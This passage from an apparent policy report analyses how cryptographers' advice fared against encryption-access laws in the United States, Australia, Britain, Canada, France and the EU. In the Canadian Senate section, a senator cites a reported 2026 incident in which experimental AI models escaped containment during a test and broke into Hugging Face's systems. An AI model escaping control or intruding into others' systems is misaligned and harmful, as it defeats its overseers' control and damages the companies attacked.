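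Diffie and Landau add that the intelligence agencies, once among the policy's main supporters, gradually pressed for it less strongly. The administration defended escrow in public as a tool for the police, and its proposals came to centre on court orders against individual suspects. These were of little use to the agencies, which wanted to collect foreign traffic in bulk.

### What the experts contributed

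The National Research Council's 1996 study was difficult to dismiss as lobbying. Congress had ordered it, thirteen of the sixteen panel members received security clearances, and the chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under Ronald Reagan. Many critics of the administration expected the panel to side with the government, but it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and that products containing DES should be easy to export. It also found that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, so officials could no longer credibly suggest that the real case for escrow was secret.

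Diffie and Landau saw no immediate change in policy after the council's study. But when Gore offered that October to allow exports of 56-bit encryption, he called the offer "broadly consistent" with the council's recommendations. Rotenberg remembered the study as very influential in Washington because people there regarded it as authoritative and independent.

Dempsey credited the cryptographers' May 1997 report with ending the government's claim to know better. His own industry-funded group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had coordinated the report, so the technical criticism and the commercial lobbying were partly the same campaign.

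The commercial argument received much less scrutiny than the technical one. Its two claims were that export limits were costing American companies sales and that foreigners would refuse to buy products with escrowed keys. There was some evidence for the first claim. The Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, and a federal advisory committee reported in 1998 that many business customers would not buy software without encryption. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, estimated that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the range was so wide that the estimate was little more than a guess.

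The second claim mattered more for escrow, but it was largely untested because hardly anyone had tried to sell such products abroad. Baker said "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies might have made escrow acceptable by keeping the keys in the customer's country, so that Turkish courts, for example, would control access to products sold in Turkey. But the NSA was in no position to argue about what customers would buy. The European Commission's rejection of escrow in October 1997 made the companies' prediction more plausible.

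### The industry hypothesis

Baker doubted that academics and civil liberties groups could have beaten escrow alone, and said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". One general hypothesis is that experts win when their advice coincides with a concentrated commercial interest, meaning that a few companies each have enough at stake to pay for a long campaign. Microsoft and RSA did, and in the early 1990s Bidzos and Bill Gates spent a day planning how to overturn the export rules. The telephone and computer users whom escrow would have affected were far more numerous, but few had enough at stake to hire a lobbyist.

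Companies supported the cryptographers for as long as opposing escrow was also good business. The hypothesis does not require them to care about the experts' reasons. AT&T accepted Clipper when the government promised to buy its telephones, and dozens of companies agreed to key recovery when doing so got them export permits.

The American case fits this hypothesis, but industry's opposition does not explain when the government abandoned escrow. Large computer companies objected in the spring of 1993, but the government kept demanding escrow for more than five years. In the meantime, internet commerce grew, which made weak encryption more costly, and foreign governments refused to join the scheme.

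One dispute also cannot show whether commercial support is necessary or merely helpful. A clear case of experts winning when companies were indifferent or opposed would show that it is not necessary. A clear case of experts losing with powerful companies on their side would show that expert advice and commercial support together are not always enough. In either case, commercial support might still improve the experts' chances.

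## Laws that accept the experts' objection in wording and keep the power

In 2018 Australia's Parliament passed a law on access to encrypted data despite opposition from Apple, Google, Facebook, cryptographers and civil liberties groups. Britain passed a law over similar opposition in 2023, and by December 2026 Canada was close to doing the same. Ministers in all three countries said they had met the experts' main objection. The Australian and Canadian texts protect companies from having to create a systemic weakness or vulnerability, a flaw that would endanger users in general. In Britain a minister told Parliament that the regulator could order scanning only where it was "technically feasible". How much the experts gained depends on what these phrases leave out and who interprets them.

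### Australia's ban on a "systemic weakness"

In July 2017 a reporter asked Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, whether the laws of mathematics would defeat his plan to make technology companies help the police read messages. Turnbull called those laws commendable but said "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". His government published a draft bill in August 2018. It received more than 15,000 submissions, most of them copies of a campaign letter, and introduced the bill ten days after the consultation closed.

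The bill created three instruments. A technical assistance request asks a company for voluntary help, and a technical assistance notice compels help that the company can already give. A technical capability notice, which shares its name with the British order, compels the company to build something new. Geist's *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?* reports Apple's warning that the government could use the law to make smart speakers eavesdrop on their owners, or to demand a tool for unlocking one person's phone even if it would unlock everyone else's too. Parliament's human rights committee found the scheme incompatible with human rights because it was unlikely to be a proportionate limit on privacy and free expression.

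Ministers wanted the law in force before Christmas, citing the risk of terrorism. On 6 December 2018, the last sitting day of the year, the Labor opposition planned to amend the bill in the Senate. But the House of Representatives had already adjourned, so any change would have delayed the law until 2019. Labor withdrew its amendments in return for a promise that the government would consider them in the new year, and the Senate passed the bill by 44 votes to 12.

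*(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Robertson and Israel, 2026) counts 173 amendments to the bill before it passed. Some of them defined "systemic weakness", which the first version had left undefined. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if someone introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The Act does not specify whether a class means all smartphones, all iPhones, or all iPhones running one version of the software. Geist notes that Australia's privacy commissioner repeatedly asked for clearer wording.

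Suppose the police want Apple to send a doctored update to one suspect's phone. The update affects one device, so it falls within the exception. But the Act also forbids a targeted weakness if it is likely to endanger information belonging to anyone else. Apple would argue, as it did in the San Bernardino case, that a thief could adapt the update for other phones. The government would answer that Apple can keep the update under guard. The dispute is again about how likely a theft is, a question cryptographers have never been able to settle.

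A company that receives a proposed capability notice can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess it. The Attorney-General must consider their report but can overrule it. An employee who reveals that a notice exists risks up to five years in prison, so other specialists would probably never hear of the disagreement.

The government has made little known use of its compulsory powers. Police agencies made seven voluntary requests in the period to June 2019 and eleven in the following year, according to official annual reports, which exclude the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO. In 2020 the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, James Renwick, reported that agencies had relied on voluntary requests and recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices. As of late 2024, according to Geist, nobody had publicly reported a capability notice.

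The law was a defeat for the experts, because they had opposed any power to make companies build access. The definition and the second test are real concessions, and they may be one reason no capability notice has become public. But a company that knows the government can compel it has a reason to agree to a voluntary request, and secrecy could hide any notice that was issued.

### Britain and "technically feasible"

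Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private as well as public messages. If no suitable product exists, Ofcom can order the company to make its best efforts to develop or find one. Like the European Commission's 2022 draft, the Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in February 2023 that the service would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said about 98 percent of its users lived outside Britain and he would not lower their security to satisfy one country. In April, seven messaging services, including Signal and WhatsApp, signed an open letter against the Online Safety Bill. In July, 68 British security and privacy researchers wrote that no existing technology could scan encrypted messages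 without undermining their privacy.

On 6 September 2023, during the Online Safety Bill's last stage in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Parkinson said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers called this a retreat, but the next day the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said, "We haven't changed the bill at all." She was right about the text, since the accuracy standards were already in it and the section that creates the power does not contain the words "technically feasible".

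A minister's speech does not bind Ofcom or a later government. British courts sometimes consult such speeches, but mainly to resolve an ambiguity in an Act. The accuracy requirement is a firmer safeguard because it is in the statute. Ofcom cannot order a company to use a product until the Secretary of State has approved accuracy standards and the product has been accredited as meeting them. Ofcom must also commission a report from an outside expert, consider whether less intrusive measures would work, and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

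Ofcom consulted on draft standards from December 2024 to March 2025 and planned to advise ministers on a final version in 2026. It is now, in effect, judging the experts' claim that no adequate scanner exists. If it decided that a scanner was accurate enough, the experts could lose without a new vote in Parliament. Ofcom would also have to decide how much the risks to the phone itself should count, since an accurate scanner can still give attackers a way in.

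The experts won a partial success that they could still lose. Ministers accepted their factual claim about present technology but kept a power that would become usable if the claim stopped being true. The messaging companies' threat to leave probably mattered at least as much as the researchers' letter, since ministers had heard the technical argument for years and conceded only after the threat.

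### Canada's Bill C-22

Canadian governments had been introducing bills of this kind since 2005 without passing them. In 2012 the public safety minister, Vic Toews, said of his surveillance bill that people "can either stand with us or with the child pornographers", and the government dropped the bill a year later. Global News' *Minister says MPs must ‘choose’ victims by fast-tracking lawful access bill* compares that remark with the argument of his successor in 2026, Gary Anandasangaree. In 2025 ministers put similar powers into a border security bill, C-2, and removed them after a public outcry. According to *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026), C-2 did not define "systemic vulnerability".

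Bill C-22, introduced in March 2026, did define it. The second part of the bill lets ministers designate "core providers" and require them to build and maintain the means for authorised people to obtain information. The public safety minister can impose the same duties on any other electronic service by confidential order, if the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves. Lyn and colleagues point out that the bill's definition of an electronic service is so broad that, read literally, it covers a sundial. As introduced, the bill also allowed ministers to make companies keep metadata, such as records of who contacted whom and from where, for up to a year.

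Lyn and colleagues think Canada urgently needs a law of this kind. Canada imposes no technical duties on service providers, while every European Union country and every other member of the G7 and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand) does. Khoo and colleagues, who wrote for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the research group Citizen Lab, reply that the American and New Zealand laws cover only telephone and internet access companies. Both statements are correct, and together they support a narrower bill than C-22.

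#### The evidence in the spring

Apple and Meta told the Commons public safety committee that the bill threatened their encryption, and Signal said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives wrote to Anandasangaree about the bill. Khoo and colleagues wanted the committee to remove the bill's entire second part. Their evidence included NSA tests of telephone switches built to comply with the American wiretapping law, which found a security flaw in every switch.

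Luc Lefebvre, of the security group Crypto Québec, questioned whether the police needed the bill. He told MPs that nobody had publicly shown that encryption was the main threat to public safety in Canada, and reminded them that the FBI had overstated its count of locked phones (Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence, Number 038*, 2026).

The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found a gap in the safeguard's wording. The bill said that a provider was "not required to comply" with an order that would make it introduce a systemic vulnerability. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Submission to the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security* (2026) explains that this excuses a company that refuses but does not stop the minister from making the order or a willing company from obeying it. Dufresne wanted the bill to state that orders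 "must not have the effect of" requiring such a vulnerability, and to define the vulnerability, as Australia does, to include anything that makes systemic encryption less effective.

#### What MPs changed

In May the government promised amendments on encryption, and in June the committee adopted them. The Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *SECU Committee Report* (2026) contains the new text. The main changes were:

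- A systemic vulnerability had been one that created a "substantial risk" to secure information. The risk now had to be only "credible", but "based on recognized international technical standards".
- The definition now excluded a risk that relates only to information about people who are under a warrant.
- A new clause exempted end-to-end encrypted services from having to decrypt messages.
- Regulations could no longer redefine terms that the Act itself defines. OpenMedia (2026), a Canadian digital rights group, had called the earlier power to define "systemic vulnerability" a blank cheque.
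- The limit on keeping metadata fell from a year to six months.

The committee also resolved a contradiction Geist had noticed, in which one section excused a provider from a harmful order and another required it to comply. It adopted half of Dufresne's wording on his main point. A provider is now excused if an order "would have the effect of requiring" a systemic vulnerability, but the bill still does not forbid such an order.

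MPs had little time to discuss any of this. Rhonda Kirkland, a Conservative member, said the committee had heard 48 witnesses in just over eight hours. On 17 June the House adopted a government motion that ended debate in the committee that night. MPs then voted on the remaining amendments, nearly a hundred by Kirkland's count, without discussing them. Liberal members answered that the opposition had spent eight and a half hours the night before on two or three amendments, according to the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026). The House passed the bill on 18 June.

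#### The Senate

Apple, Google and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce were among the final witnesses before the Senate's national security committee on 23 November. Geist (2026) reports in *No Compromise* that police groups had rejected any further change the week before. According to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026), the committee voted on 19 amendments and adopted 11, eight of which the government supported. One of the other three, passed by 10 votes to 2, required obligations under the bill to be "necessary and proportionate", as Dufresne had asked. Another, passed by 8 votes to 5, removed the reference to international standards from the definition of systemic vulnerability and extended the definition to the alteration of data, but the exclusion for people under a warrant stayed.

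Senators left the metadata rules largely alone. An attempt to reopen the question, so that providers would have to keep only the metadata they already collect, failed on a 6–6 tie. Signal keeps almost no metadata. The decryption clause would protect the content of its users' messages, but the metadata rules could still force it to start recording who talks to whom.

On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed that no order under this part of the bill could make a provider decrypt information, or circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection. Senator Tony Dean called the proposal another attempt to erode police powers, and said it was also unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. Senator Paula Simons asked him whether it could be both. Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." The amendment lost 49 to 13, and the Senate passed the bill and sent it back to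 the Commons. The government opposes the necessity test, so MPs may remove it.

Woo had argued in October that the evidence had changed since the Commons vote. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that experimental models escaped their containment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woo reasoned that if a leading laboratory could not contain experimental models, Canadians should doubt that companies could keep intruders out of an access system. The incident did not involve a wiretapping system, and senators voted against him by almost four to one.

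For the experts, C-22 is a partial success on end-to-end encryption and a defeat on nearly everything else. In 2025 they and their allies helped stop a worse version, and in 2026 they won a statutory limit on decryption that Britain's laws lack. They failed to stop the government from ordering companies to build other means of access or to keep metadata.

### What the phrases leave open

| | Australia | Britain, Online Safety Act | Canada, as the Senate amended it |
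|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "Systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" | "Technically feasible" | "Systemic vulnerability" |
| Source of its meaning | The Act | A minister's speech | The bill, which regulations can no longer override |
| Effect | Forbids the notice | Delays its use | Excuses the provider from complying |
| Who judges first | The Attorney-General, after an expert assessment if the company asks for one | Ofcom, after an outside expert's report | The provider, which can ask the minister to review an order to comply |
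| Secrecy | Prison for unauthorised disclosure | No general ban on disclosure | Ministerial orders confidential, with exceptions |

The gaps in the Canadian text are easiest to see when we apply it to the forms of access that governments have proposed. The text appears to make key escrow impossible for an end-to-end encrypted service, because escrow would mean ensuring that the police could decrypt messages to which the provider holds no key. The same clause seems to rule out adding a hidden detective to a chat.

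Client-side scanning is different because it involves no decryption. A company that objected would have to rely on the definition of systemic vulnerability and show that the scanner creates a credible risk of unauthorised access to secure information. The minister could answer that the exclusion applies because the scanner would be active only on the phones of people under a warrant. *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (Geist, 2026) argues that the exclusion leaves room for orders to build access capabilities into a provider's systems. Woo's amendment would have settled the matter by banning circumvention.

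Encryption for which the provider does hold a key gets much less protection. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, warn that the bill offers little assurance for the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing, and that orders could expose the full content of visits to websites. Bahr-Gedalia (2026), in an article for a Canadian technology industry association, predicts that whether the safeguard works will depend on how courts interpret "credible risk". But courts would rarely get to interpret the term, because the orders would be confidential and a provider could comply without challenging them.

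### The case that the safeguards are real

Anandasangaree called Bill C-22 "the right balance". Geist records him saying that breaking encryption was off limits except for a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances, and that everybody had had to put "some water in their wine". According to the anoni.net community's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), his department argued in briefing notes that the bill requires no backdoors because providers may decline any requirement that would introduce a systemic vulnerability. The journalist Justin Ling, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Bill C–22 Can Be Corrected*, agreed that the bill forces no company to create a backdoor and gives the police no new authority to intercept messages. It only obliges companies to help with interceptions that the law already allows.

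The best evidence for this view comes from comparing the three countries' laws on capability orders. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act has no exception for systemic vulnerabilities, and Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption there after the government sent it a notice under the act. Australia's law has such an exception, and Apple still offers the feature there. Two countries are too few to show that the exception made the difference, but a company with a right to refuse is clearly in a stronger position than one without it.

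General wording also has a practical advantage, because Parliament cannot list every dangerous technique in advance. A list written in 1993 would have covered chips and missed scanning. But general wording also leaves experts without a design to test. Matt Blaze could test the Clipper Chip because the government had built one. When a law lets a minister order unspecified capabilities, cryptographers can only predict what a future order might do. Once a design exists, it may be in a confidential order that they are not allowed to see. *Keys Under Doormats* had urged legislators to reject any mandate that came without a concrete design, and Australia and Canada did the opposite.

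### Why the companies lost

These cases rule out the strong form of the industry hypothesis, that expert advice and concentrated commercial interests are together enough to win. Companies may still matter, since the British concession followed their threats and Canada's clause on decryption followed similar warnings.

Political institutions explain part of the difference from the American dispute. In the 1990s the White House needed Congress to pass a mandatory escrow law, and rival committees blocked each other's bills. In Canada the Commons committee split 6 to 5 in the government's favour, and one motion ended its debate. The Australian government got its law through because the main opposition party chose not to delay it. Opponents have fewer chances to block a determined government in such systems. In both countries the objectors had to persuade legislators who were already inclined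 to vote yes, and a safeguard made that vote easier to defend.

The commercial stakes were also different. American software companies could tell their own government that escrow would cost the country exports and jobs. Apple, Google and Meta are foreign companies in Australia and Canada, and their main threat was to withdraw a service. Withdrawal would anger users, and Lefebvre reminded MPs that many politicians and police officers use Signal. But companies usually have no reason to leave until they receive an order. In December 2018 Signal said it could not build a backdoor for Australia, and it has continued to operate there. A government that gives itself the power but does not use it may never find out whether companies would have left.

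## When part of the government agrees with the experts

By Peter Swire's account, the Defense Department played a central role in the American decision of 1999. Cryptographers had wanted the same outcome for years, but a president cannot easily dismiss his own generals as naive about national security. This suggests a second hypothesis, that expert advice has more influence when security officials or another government repeat it. If so, experts should have more success when officials disagree with each other than when every agency wants access.

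In disputes over encryption in 2025, France's interior minister faced opposition from people close to his own government, and the British government faced objections from Washington.

### France's article 8 ter

French intelligence services have long been able to demand decryption keys from companies, but companies that run end-to-end encrypted services answer that they have none. In early 2025 the Senate, with the government's support, added article 8 ter to a bill against drug trafficking. The article would have required messaging companies to hand over readable messages rather than keys. Because it was introduced as an amendment during debate, it had no impact study and no opinion from the Council of State, which normally checks government bills for legal problems.

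In March the National Assembly's law committee deleted the provision with the support of nine of the eleven political groups. Three deputies, Olivier Marleix, Mathieu Lefèvre and Paul Midy, tried to restore it in a narrower form. *Amendement n° 846* (Midy, 2025) gave companies 72 hours to let authorised agents read the content they had requested. The prime minister would approve each company's method after hearing from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

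The text did not specify a method. Opponents expected a hidden participant, the "ghost" that Levy and Robinson had proposed in 2018. An explanatory note to one hostile amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, said the company could either intercept messages at its server, which breaks the encryption, or add a ghost user. The note also said that Signal and the French messenger Olvid publish their code, so anyone could read the lines that created the ghost. That would make the ghost hard to hide, although reading the code would not by itself let an outsider use it. EDRi, an alliance of European digital rights groups, told deputies in an open letter that a ghost amounts to a backdoor.

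### The interior minister's case

Bruno Retailleau, the interior minister, defended the new version on the evening of 20 March, according to the Assemblée nationale's verbatim record, *Compte rendu intégral, 3e séance du jeudi 20 mars 2025* (2025). He said that criminals and terrorists had moved en masse to encrypted services, and that police knew this from the phones they recovered after attacks. He also said, though deputies had no way to check it, that the power would probably have halved the nine months it took to recapture Mohamed Amra, a trafficker whose accomplices killed two prison officers when they freed him in 2024.

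Under his safeguards, an independent commission would give an opinion on each request, and the Council of State would settle disagreements. A panel chaired by ANSSI would check that each company's method respected encryption. He promised that there would be no backdoor and no ghost participant.

The technical part of his speech was much weaker. He argued that access without a backdoor was possible, citing Apple's 2021 photo scanner, which he said had worked, and WhatsApp's button for reporting messages. Apple never switched the scanner on. The button works because the person reporting a message already has a readable copy and chooses to send it to WhatsApp. Antoine Léaument, a deputy of the radical left, raised this problem when he asked whether the minister was counting on drug traffickers to report each other.

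Marleix's better argument was that the law should treat messaging services and telephone companies alike. A telephone company can let the police listen to a suspect's calls because it carries them unencrypted. Éric Bothorel, a deputy from the president's party, replied that a messaging company treated the same way would hand over the scrambled text it carries.

### Who opposed it inside the state

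Opponents often said that the government itself was divided, but the evidence for this varies a lot from one official to the next.

Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, of the far-right National Rally, told the Assembly that Clara Chappaz, the digital minister, had disavowed Retailleau. That is a hostile deputy's account. She was not against access in every form, because, according to the head of the service that carries out French wiretaps, she had warned senators about the side effects of a proposed legal ban on backdoors.

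The association of French data protection officers, AFCDP (2025), quoted Guillaume Poupard, who ran ANSSI until 2022, as calling the approach "dangerous" despite its apparent appeal. Lopez-Liguori said he had described even the rewritten amendments as moronic. AFCDP also cited a 2016 ANSSI analysis in favour of widespread encryption, but Poupard ran the agency at the time, so the analysis is not independent of his 2025 comments.

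ANSSI's serving head, Vincent Strubel, was far more careful. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2025), he told deputies in July that, as ANSSI's representative, he could hardly speak against a ban on backdoors. He added that the ban might no longer be necessary, since article 8 ter was gone, and that none of the options for access was fully satisfactory. No speaker had quoted him in the evening debate of 20 March.

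The opposition that could stop the article came from the president's own party in the Assembly. Vincent Caure, who steered the bill through the chamber, and Florent Boudié, who chaired the law committee, both spoke against restoring it. The party could not agree on a position and gave its members a free vote.

### The debate and the vote

Paul Christophle, a Socialist, said the hacking powers the police already had let them into every app on one suspect's phone, while article 8 ter would open one app on everybody's phone. Retailleau answered that agents would read only the messages they had permission to read. Both were describing the same system, in which the permission would cover one person but the company would have to build the capability for everyone.

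Several deputies used foreign examples loosely. Lopez-Liguori cited Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, as an example of a backdoor required by law. He also said that Britain had passed a similar law in 2019 and never dared to apply it. He probably meant the Online Safety Act of 2023, and Britain had just used a different law against Apple.

Philippe Latombe, a centrist, cited "the unanimous opinion of cryptographers", along with the scientific literature and the cybersecurity industry. That was slightly overstated, since it could be true only of cryptographers who publish their views. He also said that the government was about to put European cybersecurity rules into French law and would then have to tell companies to encrypt everything. Latombe and Retailleau both relied on a 2024 European Court of Human Rights ruling against Russia over an order to decrypt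 messages. Latombe said the ruling condemned the new article, while Retailleau said it threatened the existing French law, which was less targeted.

Before the final vote, deputies undermined the article by passing *Sous-amendement n° 1006* (Delaporte, 2025), which exempted any company that could show it was technically unable to comply. The electronic voting system then failed three times, so the presiding deputy called all 577 members by name. The Assembly rejected the article by 119 votes to 24, with six abstentions.

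The margin probably overstates the opposition to access. Only about a quarter of the deputies took part, and the exemption had already left the article's supporters with little reason to vote for it.

### Were the deputies persuaded?

Officials might side with experts because the experts convinced them, or because the advice happens to serve their own purposes. The difference matters to people who hope to repeat the success, because they can plan how to persuade officials but have to find ones whose interests already match the advice.

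There is some evidence that experts persuaded politicians in France. Boudié said that he had consulted specialists before deciding. He and Latombe also supported the bill's other surveillance powers, including algorithms that search communications data and the interception of satellite links. The technical objection better explains why they treated article 8 ter differently than a general dislike of surveillance or a wish to embarrass the minister would.

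It explains the opposition parties less well. Léaument's party opposed the algorithms too, and the National Rally welcomed a chance to attack the government. But even the National Rally, in its committee amendment to delete the article, published by the Assemblée nationale, argued that companies could comply only by putting backdoors in everyone's communications. The experts had at least given rival parties an argument they could all use.

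ANSSI's job is to defend French networks, and it employs cryptographers to do so. Its interests and expertise therefore favor the same policies, so it does not fit neatly into either group.

### When the experts' allies asked for more

The Senate had meanwhile added an article, 16 bis, to a separate cybersecurity bill. The article barred anyone from forcing encryption providers to install master keys or any other means of gaining access without the user's consent. This would have made the experts' advice a permanent rule.

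The intelligence services jointly opposed the ban. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2025), Mahamadou Diarra, from the office that coordinates them, told deputies that the ban would stop officials from even considering the options. Céline Berthon, head of the domestic intelligence service, wanted to know whether the state could extend its arrangements with telephone companies to messaging platforms. She accepted that Parliament might decide against access, as long as it knew the consequences.

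Pascal Chauve, who runs the wiretapping service, argued that if the police could never get messages from companies, they would have to hack phones, which also exposes a suspect's files, contacts and camera. He said demand for hacking tools would rise and foreign companies would supply them. Some of the cryptographers had recommended hacking as the lesser evil, and Chauve was describing its drawbacks from the perspective of the people who would do it.

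The government asked deputies to delete the ban, article 16 bis. In September 2025, as a special committee prepared to consider it, the law firm Entropy wrote that the article had become the bill's main point of contention. The government had earlier let its deputies vote freely on access, but it was now trying to keep the possibility of access open. Its divisions had helped the experts defeat one badly prepared proposal, but they were much less useful for winning a lasting guarantee.

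### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Home Office served its technical capability notice on Apple in early 2025, and newspapers soon found out. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that February, and American officials began to object. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In a letter to two members of Congress, she warned that such an order could violate Americans' privacy and create an opening for hostile hackers. Martin reports that President Trump compared the British order to "something that you hear about with China".

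The pressure seems to have worked for a time. In July an official in Britain's technology department told the *Financial Times* that the issue had annoyed the American vice-president and that "the Home Office is basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' encrypted data.

Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing for a withdrawal. Apple did not restore Advanced Data Protection in Britain.

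American officials had repeated the cryptographers' warning, and after Salt Typhoon American agencies had their own reason to believe it, but the officials bargained for the protection of Americans. The result helped Apple's customers in the United States and changed nothing for those in Britain. Someone who fully accepted the technical argument might also have stopped there, since Apple could comply with the narrower order by withholding a feature in Britain without weakening it elsewhere. Even so, the simplest explanation is that American officials stopped objecting once their own citizens were safe.

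This case counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The experts had a more powerful ally than they could expect to find inside the British government, and they still got only a narrower order.

### How secrecy limited what experts could say

French deputies knew the text they were voting on. Outside specialists could read the 72-hour deadline, work out which methods would meet it, and answer the minister's examples within hours.

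British law forbids a company to reveal a notice without permission. Before giving one, the home secretary must consult the company and consider whether the notice is technically feasible, and a senior judge must approve it. If the company asks for a review, a board with members from industry and the agencies considers the technical requirements. The procedure does not provide for an outside cryptographer. When news of one notice leaked, specialists could object to such notices in principle, but they could not say whether this one demanded stored keys, new software or only the end of a feature.

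Apple also had to ask permission to discuss the matter in Washington. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of Congress wrote that the British government had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff but had forbidden it to brief Congress. The British government therefore chose which foreign politicians could hear the technical objections in detail.

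Most of the litigation was about secrecy. Apple challenged the first notice in early 2025, and the government wanted even the existence of the case kept out of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's daily list. That April the tribunal allowed the parties' names to be published. It later dismissed the claim because of a change in circumstances that it did not describe, possibly the replacement of the first notice. Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, brought a separate case with two individuals. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the powers dangerous and disproportionate.

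Apple filed its second claim in July 2026. At the September hearing, the judges excluded the campaign groups from part of the case, and both the groups and Apple from another part. A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of those excluded. On 19 November the judges ruled that the notice's existence could be public. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the government had already broken its own policy of silence. The judges inferred that it had authorised officials to brief the press as well as letting Apple brief the Americans.

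They have yet to consider whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The government's fullest disclosure came after the ruling, when a spokesperson said the notice only required Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. This detail is fairly important because an order to preserve access raises different risks from an order to build it. Independent experts could have used the detail almost two years earlier.

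It is hard to say whether openness would have changed the decision. The Home Office already knew the general objections, and it could ask the cryptographers at GCHQ. But those cryptographers work for an agency that wants access, and outsiders could not check their advice.

### Where the agencies agreed with each other

Australia passed its 2018 encryption law over the experts' objections, and no security agency took their side. The domestic intelligence agency and the federal police both asked Parliament to pass it. So did the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects foreign intelligence and also runs the national cybersecurity centre. Days after the vote, the directorate's head, Mike Burgess, published a rebuttal of what he called myths about the law, including the claim that it would weaken everybody's security. Members of Parliament who wanted a second opinion could not get one from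 inside the government.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is similarly part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and Ian Levy was the centre's technical director when he co-wrote the ghost proposal. France separates cybersecurity from intelligence, and its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister's office. That may be why a former head of ANSSI felt free to attack the interior minister's plan, and why the plan's opponents could invoke the agency's name.

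Canada fits the pattern less well. Its cybersecurity centre is also part of its signals intelligence agency, and no security agency publicly opposed the access powers in the 2025 border bill, but ministers withdrew them after a public outcry.

| Dispute | Officials on the experts' side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1993–1999 | None of weight at first; later the Defense Department, by Swire's account | The government gives up escrow after more than five years |
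| Australia, 2018 | No security agency | Parliament passes the law |
| France, March 2025 | ANSSI's former head, two leading deputies of the president's party and, reportedly, the digital minister | The Assembly rejects the article |
| Britain and Apple, 2025–2026 | The American government, until the order excluded Americans | A narrower order |
| Canada, bill C-2, 2025 | No security agency | Ministers withdraw the powers |
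| Canada, bill C-22, 2026 | The Privacy Commissioner and two US House committee chairs | Both houses pass it with a limit on decryption |

Allies in government therefore seem helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient. The allies also had different powers in the French and British cases. Caure and Boudié could vote in the chamber that was deciding, and they had colleagues who trusted them on security because they had supported the rest of the bill. Gabbard could threaten the British government with a diplomatic quarrel, but the government could end the quarrel by giving her what she had asked for.

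## The EU scanning regulation: blocking a law and passing one

The French National Assembly could reject article 8 ter in a single vote, but a European Union law has to get through several. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council, where the 27 national governments vote, and the directly elected European Parliament each adopt a position. Negotiators then merge the positions in meetings called trilogues, and both institutions must approve the result. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage at which one institution or a minority can stop a proposal. The Commission proposed its regulation against child sexual abuse online on 11 May 2022, and by early December 2026 the Council and Parliament had not agreed on it.

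The proposal's main instrument was the detection order, which could require services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to detect abuse material. Organisations, companies and security experts objected the next day in Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022). Critics soon nicknamed the plan Chat Control.

The nickname also refers to an older law. EU privacy rules forbid companies to inspect private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let them voluntarily scan unencrypted ones for abuse. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the permanent regulation was supposed to replace it by then.

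### The Council's own lawyers

In April 2023 the Council's Legal Service, which advises the governments, warned that orders to search the messages of people under no suspicion would probably violate the right to privacy. Ministers can ignore such advice, but the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law. In 2014 it annulled a directive that had made telephone companies keep records of everyone's calls. Governments that supported the search orders therefore risked spending years on a law that the Court would annul.

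Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that in 2026 the lawyers also rejected a compromise text that would have made scanning voluntary, because it still allowed general searches of private communication. They did not object to voluntary scanning of public content.

Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It accepted detection orders, but only from a judicial authority, for a limited time, as a last resort and against people under suspicion. It excluded end-to-end encrypted services altogether.

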